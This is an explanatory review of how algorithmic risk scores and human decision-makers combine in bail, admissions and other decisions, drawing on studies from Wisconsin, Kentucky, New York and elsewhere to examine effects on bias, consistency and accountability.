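# Effects of combining algorithmic and human decisions on bias, consistency and accountability

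## What is a combined decision, and what do bias, consistency and accountability mean?

A combined decision is one to which both an algorithm and a person contribute; either may make the final decision. An algorithm here means any fixed procedure that turns recorded case data into a score, a recommendation or an outcome, from a paper points table to a language model. Courts, welfare offices, tax authorities, hospitals, banks and employers all make combined decisions. Advocates hope that combining the two will make decisions fairer and more consistent. Critics fear that it will perpetuate old prejudices and leave nobody accountable for the result. Much of the evidence comes from criminal courts, because researchers can check predictions against definite outcomes such as a missed court date or a new arrest.

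### A bail hearing in Wisconsin

WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) follows a 27-year-old man who came before a court commissioner on 25 May 2018, after eleven days in the Dane County jail. Court commissioners are the judicial officers who handle first hearings there. The man had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. One criminal complaint alleged that he had punched his fiancée and taken her phone when she called 911. The commissioner could release him on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or demand cash that he probably did not have.

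The commissioner also had a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), its developers chose the inputs by analysing past case records from about 300 US jurisdictions. The PSA does not require an interview with the defendant. Employees of the clerk's office fill in the answers from online court records, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). *How the PSA Works*, by APPR, a US initiative that supports courts using the tool, lists nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA does not use race or sex.

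Each factor is worth points. Four factors count toward a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, seven count toward a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and five determine whether a "violence flag" appears. The man scored 4 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest, with no flag. The alleged assault could count only toward the flag, because the two scores don't include the current charge.

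The county turns scores into a recommendation using a second table, the Decision Making Framework, which matches scores to release conditions. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, point out that the scoring rules are the same everywhere but the framework can differ between jurisdictions. Two defendants with the same record can therefore receive the same scores but different recommendations in two counties, because local officials have chosen different levels of supervision for the same risk. In this case the recommendation was a signature bond with no conditions.

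At the hearing, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the public defender asked for a second chance. The commissioner said he thought it was "a close call" but would go along with the assessment, and he ordered the signature bond. Demanding cash would have been an override, which is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation.

### Who does what

In Dane County, the algorithm makes a recommendation and a person decides. New York City uses the same arrangement on a larger scale. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined cases from 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's Release Assessment recommended release without bail in 88% of the cases examined, and judges were free to disagree.

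The order can also be reversed, with a person entering data and the algorithm's output taking effect as the decision. In Australian aged care, for instance, an assessor records an older person's condition and an algorithm uses that record to set the level of support. Human judgement still affects the decision through how the assessor describes the person.

In other combined decisions, an algorithm selects cases and a person handles them. Pretrial supervision comes close to this. In the model table in APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, higher scores correspond to closer monitoring, and staff then decide whether a monthly check-in happens in person, by telephone or by video. The selection is not fully automatic, because a judicial officer must approve the monitoring level.

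The last arrangement leaves ordinary cases to the algorithm and exceptions to a person. One example is Wisconsin's misdemeanour bail schedule, which sets a statewide amount for each offence. According to Greiner and colleagues, a Dane County arrestee who pays that amount can leave before any hearing, while one who cannot pay goes before a commissioner. Cases therefore reach a human decider because the arrestee lacks money, not because the schedule fits the case badly.

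### What each side knows

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, offer a compact notation for what the algorithm and the person each contribute. Let Y be the outcome that both try to predict, such as a missed court date. Then:

- X is the recorded data. In the Wisconsin case these are the nine factors.
- U is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person can see and the algorithm cannot.
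- e stands for cues that carry little or no information about Y but affect the person anyway, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. (The original symbol is the Greek epsilon.)

The machine prediction is f(X) and the human prediction is g(X, U, e), where f and g describe how each turns inputs into a forecast. The combined decision D draws on both predictions and on aims unrelated to forecasting, such as deterrence or retribution.

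Dane County's commissioners have plenty of U. Imai and colleagues report that the commissioners had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and that defence lawyers sometimes told them about the arrestee's work and family in the area and how long the arrestee had lived there. But nobody labels a cue as U or e in advance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under e, yet judges infer remorse largely from demeanour. Only data on outcomes can establish whether such a cue predicts anything, and a judge has none at a hearing that lasts minutes.

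Public debate tends to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the algorithm predicts well, so that f(X) is close to Y. The second is whether it predicts better than people do, so that f(X) is closer to Y than g(X, U, e) is. The third is whether giving it to people improves D. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue, a tool can predict well and still do no better than judges. Even a tool that predicts better than judges can fail to improve their decisions if they ignore its advice or follow it in the wrong cases.

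Pretrial risk tools predict moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six tools, including the PSA, which found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5. A tool can also predict less well in a particular place than in the studies behind it. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that rates of missed court dates in Dane County rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest.

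That report comes from a randomised trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners received the printout in about half of the hearings, chosen effectively at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the trial to compare the judge alone, the algorithm alone, and the judge with the algorithm. The comparison is difficult because of selective labels (nobody observes what a person would have done under the decision he or she did not get), but the random assignment lets them measure some differences exactly and put limits on others. For missed court dates and new violent offences, following the recommendation automatically would have produced more errors than the judge did. The algorithm tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The judge's error rate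 was little changed when the judge saw the recommendation.

Adherence, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the recommendation, can overstate how much the person relies on it. In the same data, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and in 69.9% without it, when the judge had not seen the recommendation. The printout therefore accounts for less than six percentage points of the agreement.

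Even a real change in decisions may not change outcomes. Danser and colleagues found that among arrestees with a score of 5 for new arrests, commissioners granted signature bonds in 45% of cases with the printout and 58% without it. New criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the printout and 27% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One explanation they offer, as a best guess, is that bail itself hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but behave on low cash bail, or show some similar effect of bail. If so, a much more accurate algorithm would also have made little difference. The county has kept the tool, which the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* lists as something commissioners may consult but need not follow.

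The effects of combining algorithmic and human decisions can also change over time. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that the overnight introduction of risk scores in a large Texas county raised the use of bonds without payment by 6.5% and cut pretrial detention by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted beyond two months, so an evaluation that stopped after six weeks would have made the scores look successful.

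### Bias, disparity and discrimination

"Bias" has at least three meanings. In the statistical sense, it means systematic error: errors tend to fall in the same direction, so they do not cancel out over many cases as random errors would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool that scores women by the same rule as men can overpredict women's reoffending.

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, either raw or among people with the same risk or merit. For example, in the counts from Imai and colleagues, 71% of the 366 non-white men and 76% of the 381 white men whose hearings had no printout received a signature bond. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce this raw disparity. It could also reflect differences in the two groups' charges or records.

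Discrimination is treating people in one group worse than equally placed people in another. A judge who demands cash from a Black defendant but accepts a signature from a white one with the same charge, record and ties to the area is discriminating. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding who is equally placed. A researcher who has only X can compare people with the same record, but the judge may have responded to something in U. The tool that scores women by the men's rule gives a man and a woman with identical records the same score, so it doesn't discriminate if "equally placed" means having the same record, but it does disadvantage women if the term means having the same actual risk.

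### Consistency

A decider, or a whole court, is consistent when its decisions have little noise, which here means unwanted variation across similar cases. Noise can occur between deciders, as when two magistrates would set different bail for the same defendant, or within one decider over time.

Noise is a property of decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also use "noise" for e in the notation above, but their e is an input, the irrelevant cue. Fatigue can cause noise, but so can a difference between the firm rules that two judges apply, even if neither judge is ever tired. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes something like this in Harris County, Texas, where small formulas capture most of what individual judges do in misdemeanour bail hearings, yet some judges differ quite a lot in how they treat similar defendants.

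Different cases should get different decisions, so variation is not in itself a problem. Greiner and colleagues found in their interim data that bail types and amounts varied less when the commissioner had the printout. Commissioners may have begun to treat similar cases more alike, or they may have begun to overlook differences that mattered. We can't tell which from the drop in overall variation alone.

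A decision can be perfectly consistent and still biased. A fixed formula returns the same score for the same record every time, so if it overstates women's risk, it does so for every woman with that record. If judges decide instead and disagree, some of those women might get a better result.

### Accountability

The standard definition of accountability, from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to an account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a commissioner is accountable for a bail order if a reviewing judge can demand reasons for it and change it.

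Two features of Bovens's definition of accountability matter for combined decisions. First, consequences only have to be possible, and they can include the forum blocking or amending a decision, or even damaging publicity, as well as punishment. Second, transparency is not enough for accountability. Anyone can look up the PSA's nine factors, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to defend the weights, or the local table that converts scores into recommendations, before a particular forum.

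Accuracy alone does not make a decision accountable. COMPAS, another risk tool widely used in US courts, belongs to a private company that provides limited documentation of how it works, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Even if its scores were excellent, a defendant who wanted to contest one would struggle to find out what had produced it, and a judge who had relied on it could say that the score was high but not why.

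## How do people respond to an algorithm's advice?

People may ignore an algorithm's advice or follow it too readily. Some follow it selectively, accepting it for one kind of person and rejecting it for another. Advice can also change a decision without changing the decision-maker's view of the case, because it changes the consequences they would face for a mistake. The reason for the response matters because training might help an official who trusts a bad score, but it would do little for one who follows the score to avoid blame.

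*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) recounts early experiments with differing results. Some found "algorithm aversion", in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make errors, even when it still did better than the human alternative. Others found "algorithm appreciation", in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. These findings can both be true, since people may trust an algorithm until they see it fail.

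### Ignoring the advice

In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This alone doesn't show that they ignored the advice, because participants who already agreed with it had no reason to change their predictions. Clearer evidence comes from a second study, in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted reoffending more accurately than those who didn't, but did so much worse than the algorithm alone that they would have been better off copying it.

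Those experiments did not involve real defendants. The ideal test of whether a score influences real decisions would change only the score and keep the case the same. But deliberately showing officials a worse score for some people would be unethical when something important depends on the decision. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

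The researchers built two models that estimated an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The models used the same method and the same kinds of data, but one learned from a single past admissions cycle and the other from two. They were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. They also saw no measure of the algorithm's uncertainty, although the paper's title could suggest that they did. The experiment tested whether the choice of score affected the admission decision.

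Showing officers the higher of the two models' scores had little or no effect on admission. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, it raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). If officers had been relying on the score, a wider gap between the two models should have had a larger effect, but the estimates for wider gaps varied between positive and negative with no clear pattern.

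The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point, but a one-point increase, from about 4% to 5%, would still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter.

It is also unclear how the officers used the scores. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have given them little weight, or may have taken them seriously but treated a gap of a point or two as meaningless. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. It set no cut-off and did not recommend admitting or rejecting anyone, so the officers had no instruction to disobey.

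Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores affected decisions. This is weak evidence because the models had learned to predict the officers' own choices. Officers would have admitted high-scoring applicants more often even without looking at the scores.

An algorithm's influence can also fade. According to Lee and colleagues, when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time. Similarly, risk scores affected bail in a Texas county for only two months.

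### Following it too readily

Automation bias means following an algorithm's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. A clerk who accepts a wrong score with no way to check it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. To detect the bias, researchers need cases in which the advice was wrong and the person had enough information to notice.

In a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, people who monitored an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. This is worse than intervening at random, which would catch bad recommendations as often as good ones. The paper's title describes the effect of putting a human in the loop as "increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy". The monitors may have trusted the algorithm blindly, or the cases it got most wrong may also have been difficult for people,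 so that the monitors had no better answer to offer.

Workers at a US child welfare hotline, who use a risk score to help decide which reports about children need a closer look, did the opposite. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Hotline workers can check the score against the details of the report. That may explain much of the contrast with Sele and Chugunova's monitors, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

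Errors in recommended sentences can influence judges. Many US courts use guidelines that recommend a sentence based on the details of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations that were too high or too low because of these errors affected the sentences judges imposed. The 2012 study compared cases with the same characteristics, so the facts of the case can't explain the effect. Whether this is automation bias depends on whether the judges had enough information to recalculate the recommendation.

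### When advice changes the cost of a mistake

McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that a judge's mistake can come to light after releasing someone but not after keeping them in jail. In August 2018, for example, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can prove that the bail was a mistake, because nobody can observe what White would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. The same problem arises when a bank refuses a loan. Decision-makers who worry about blame therefore have a reason to be harsh.

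Albright's study tests whether an official recommendation weakens that reason. It covers an earlier period in Kentucky, from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges usually set bail by telephone. A pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The officer also filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for instance, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Totals from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the total.

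On 8 June 2011, a new state law, House Bill 463, took effect. It recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring formula stayed the same, but the prediction now came with a recommendation. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

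The formula recommended lenient bail in about 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting it in only 32%. According to Albright, matching existing practice would have meant recommending lenient bail for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The formula could rank defendants by risk, but people had to decide how much risk to accept, and the legislature and judges disagreed about that.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who fell below the cut-off, with high-risk defendants, before and after the law. The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for the low- and moderate-risk groups and barely changed for the high-risk group. Albright excluded many minor offences because the law also directed police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which could have changed the mix of defendants.

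A second comparison focuses on cases close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation. The chance of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. Just below the cut-off, the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

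Officers did not have to mention the risk level before the law, so some judges may have heard it regularly only after June 2011, which could explain part of the 6.2 points. Albright estimated how often judges had been hearing the level from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of these gaps suggests that judges had used the level in about 80% of cases before the law.

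This makes it possible to put limits on the answer. Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Since the level was new in about 20% of cases,

R + 0.2 × L = 6.2 percentage points.

Albright's data put L between 0 and 8.1 points, so R must be between 4.6 and 6.2 points. From a base of 16%, that is a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases. McKay's article gives 50% for the same cases, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the study.

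Lenient bail also became more common for defendants whose low risk was already obvious because they faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk points. Its rate in this group rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though telling a judge that such a person is low risk adds almost nothing. The weakest part of the evidence is the period before the law, which lasts less than three months because Kentucky had revised the formula in March 2011, so the estimates for that period are imprecise.

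Why would a recommendation matter to judges who already knew the risk? Albright's answer is that it shields them from blame. In her model, a judge compares two expected costs and demands money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention.

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested after lenient bail, and P(detention) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail because of money bail. The costs are damage to the judge's own reputation. In an invented example, misconduct has a 20% chance and would do 3 units of damage, while detention has a 40% chance and would do 1 unit. The left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.4, so the judge demands money. If the legislature has recommended leniency and will take half the blame for any misconduct, the damage from misconduct falls to 1.5 units and the left side falls to 0.3. The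 judge then grants lenient bail, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

A recommendation that only passed on a prediction should not have changed the decisions of judges who already had that prediction. The increase in lenient bail is therefore evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but it doesn't establish that judges were responding to blame. They may have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. They may also have learned from the law how much risk the state would tolerate. Each of these would also increase lenient bail below the cut-off and leave it unchanged above. Albright doesn't measure blame directly. The abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* on the Minneapolis Fed's website is more cautious than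 the April 2025 version, and refers to recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability.

Some anecdotal evidence from elsewhere supports the blame explanation. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. These cases show how officials can avoid blame by following a recommendation and attract it by departing from one.

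*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a more systematic study of judges in competitive partisan elections, found that those up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. The algorithm was no more reliable before elections, so the natural explanation is that the judges had more at stake. Fear of blame for ignoring the recommendation may be only part of the reason, because a judge who wanted to look tough before a vote would also detain more high-risk defendants.

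Recommendations from an employer can also have large effects. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Following it selectively

Selective adherence means following an algorithm more readily when its advice fits one's own beliefs or stereotypes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), an earlier version of the Kentucky study, reports what looks like an example. The new recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards white defendants below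 the cut-off received it more often than Black defendants with identical risk scores.

If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual difference was 9.3 points, so most of the gap came from how judges used the recommendation.

The racial difference in the effect of Kentucky's law came mostly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges accepting the recommendation for white defendants and rejecting it for Black defendants with the same score. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. On average, when a judge's share of Black defendants was 10 points higher,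 the response was about 4 points weaker. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

The recommendation helped Black defendants less mainly because they tended to come before judges who followed it less. This is a serious problem for a policy that is supposed to treat defendants with equal scores equally, but it is weak evidence that individual judges follow the recommendation selectively by race. It is uncertain why judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect elected judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places, and also considers differences in judges' experience and in how competitive their elections are.

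The April 2025 version of the study no longer includes this analysis and doesn't explain why. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website doesn't mention race either. The paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025, according to the CV of Albright (2025). Authors often cut a section for length or focus, so its absence doesn't mean the result was wrong. An earlier study by Stevenson (2018) of the same law also traced changes in racial disparity to differences between courts. But the figures of 17.5 and 9.4 points come from a superseded draft, so they deserve less confidence than the estimate for marginal cases.

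Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges' departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice varied with a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges were often lenient towards young people despite their high risk scores. Many people would defend that, since a judge may think a 19-year-old less blameworthy even when the risk of reoffending is high. But departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read this as a possible sign of bias against an out-group, though the judges may also have been responding to private information that happened to differ between the groups.

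### Do officials simply rubber-stamp the algorithm?

US judges often override an algorithm's advice, contrary to critics' frequent claim that the human role is a formality because busy officials will approve whatever the algorithm proposes. Kentucky's law raised the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants from 31% to about 50%, so judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance, but their review is not systematic and mostly covers US judges. These judges have more independence than a benefits clerk with a daily quota, so the conclusion may not hold for every office.

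People also deferred to advice before it came from algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who stops following the prosecutor and follows a risk tool instead may be no more deferential than before.

Override rates are a poor guide to how much influence an algorithm has, because a low rate may only mean that the recommendations match existing practice. Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendation in half of all cases, yet it shifted their decisions by about 15 percentage points. Dane County's commissioners overrode the recommendation only half as often, but the printout raised agreement with it by less than 6 percentage points. The difference arose because officials in Dane County set recommendations that mostly matched what commissioners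 were already doing, while Kentucky's were far more lenient than its judges had been.

High agreement can arise even when the algorithm has no influence on the official. Suppose an official approves 90% of applications, an algorithm recommends approving 90%, and the two sets of decisions are statistically independent. They will agree on 82% of applications, with 81% approved by both and 1% refused by both. An auditor who saw only the 82% might conclude that the official was rubber-stamping the recommendations, even though the official had never seen them.

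Even when people follow advice because they received it, they may be right to do so. An official who accepts advice in the 95% of cases where it is good and rejects it in the 5% where it is wrong has very high adherence and no automation bias. Someone who overrides half of all recommendations may still have the bias, if the accepted half includes recommendations that the file plainly contradicts. Sele and Chugunova's monitors intervened less when the advice was poor, while the child welfare workers departed from it more. An adherence rate averaged over good and bad advice would not show that difference.

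## When does human discretion improve on the algorithm?

Human discretion improves on an algorithm when officials' overrides prevent more harm than they cause, even if officials miss most of the algorithm's mistakes. This is hard to do. In one US city, about nine judges in ten would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking of defendants. In Senegal, officials were worse than a formula at valuing houses, but tax inspectors were better than a formula at choosing whom to audit.

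### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an algorithm makes yes-or-no recommendations in 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. An official overrides 10 of the recommendations. If 4 of those 10 were wrong, the official corrects 4 errors and creates 6 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 22. An official who picked the 10 cases at random would, on average, correct 2 errors and create 8, for a total of 26.

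In general, if the algorithm makes A errors and the official overrides n recommendations, of which a share p were wrong, then

errors after overrides = A + n × (1 − 2p).

The last term is negative only when p is more than one half. If all errors are equally serious, overriding the algorithm therefore helps only when the official is right in more than half of the overrides. The official who was right in 4 cases out of 10 did twice as well as random picking, which takes some insight into where the algorithm goes wrong, but the overrides still introduced more errors than they corrected.

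This test is harder to pass when the algorithm is better, because there are fewer errors to find. Suppose an official's overrides are always twice as likely as random ones to catch an error. If the algorithm errs in 40 cases out of 100, 80% of the overrides will be right. If it errs in only 5 out of 100, just 10% will be right.

Errors rarely cost the same. In a bail case, let R be the cost of releasing someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime, and let D be the cost of detaining someone who would have done neither. Changing a recommendation from release to detention pays when

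p × R > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (R + D).

If a wrongful release is three times as harmful as a wrongful detention, the threshold for overrides from release to detention falls from 50% to 25%, and the threshold for overrides from detention to release rises to 75%.

Weighting errors by severity can change the assessment of the official who was right 4 times out of 10. If all 10 overrides changed release to detention, they avoided 4 wrongful releases at 3 units each and added 6 wrongful detentions at 1 unit each, for a net gain of 6 units even though the number of errors rose. If all 10 changed detention to release, the result is a net loss of 14 units. Someone who considered a wrongful detention three times as bad as a wrongful release would reach the opposite conclusions.

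These harms fall on everyone the decision affects. A judge who mainly fears blame, as in Albright's model, will detain people at a lower level of risk than the public interest justifies.

Officials can also accept the algorithm's prediction but override its recommendation because they would tolerate a different level of risk, as in Kentucky. A study that only counts errors would treat these overrides as failures of prediction, so researchers measuring skill have to separate disagreements about values from prediction errors.

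### What laboratory experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

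Vaccaro and colleagues compared tasks with different scoring by using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Both results can hold because good advice can improve people's decisions without making them as good as the advice.

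Despite the average loss, the combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, outperforming people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

One research team, whose work Vaccaro and colleagues describe, used the same set-up for several tasks. These are its results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
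|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks, so people had equally many mistakes to correct. When they departed from the AI's answers, the net effect was 4 more errors per 100 cases on the hotel reviews and 17 fewer on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

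Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference on average. The type of task did matter. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two. On creative tasks such as writing, it scored 0.19 above, although that gain could be due to chance. Most decisions in courts and benefit offices resemble the fixed-choice tasks.

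Comparing a human-algorithm combination with the better of the two alone sets a demanding standard. Nobody running an office knows in advance whether the human or the algorithm will perform better, and picking the better one after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, because whichever got lucky is more likely to be picked. Many experiments also do not test the main argument for human discretion, which is that an official may know something about the case that nobody has recorded. A person judging a hotel review, for example, sees only the text that the AI sees.

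AI systems have become much stronger since mid-2023. If the earlier pattern holds, people should find it harder to add anything, because the AI will be better than they are at more tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, returned to the question with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as language models). People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

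The loss was 0.23 in the first analysis and 0.35 in the second, but the difference isn't good evidence that the loss has grown. The margins of error overlap, the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments, and the second figure drops to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues leave out experiments with unusual results. AI agents also searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability.

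The newer analysis is also less relevant to public offices than its size suggests. It excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include most bail scores. Because it covers only peer-reviewed work, many of its experiments probably used models that are now outdated.

Two of its findings could still matter to someone designing a combined decision. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the first analysis. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may explain them.

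### Bail judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the strongest evidence on overrides in real cases. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest scores for new crime and releasing everyone else, mostly with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

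The setting suits the question because the law gave judges a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Judges could not lawfully detain someone as punishment, for instance, so no other lawful purpose could justify an override that led to more misconduct.

A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one, simply because the strict judge releases only the safest defendants. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking but preferred a different cut-off would perform exactly as well as the algorithm.

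The outcomes of detained defendants are missing because of selective labels. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate those outcomes by comparing stricter and more lenient judges.

Angelova and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if judges had followed the algorithm's ranking. The abstract on the *Review of Economic Studies* website gives the same 90/10 split.

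An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%. The benchmark here is choosing defendants at random without the algorithm, rather than overriding the algorithm at random as in the example of 100 cases.

Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of people committing misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants, because the judges had released only 83% of defendants. The lower rate mainly reflects how poorly the judges chose whom to detain.

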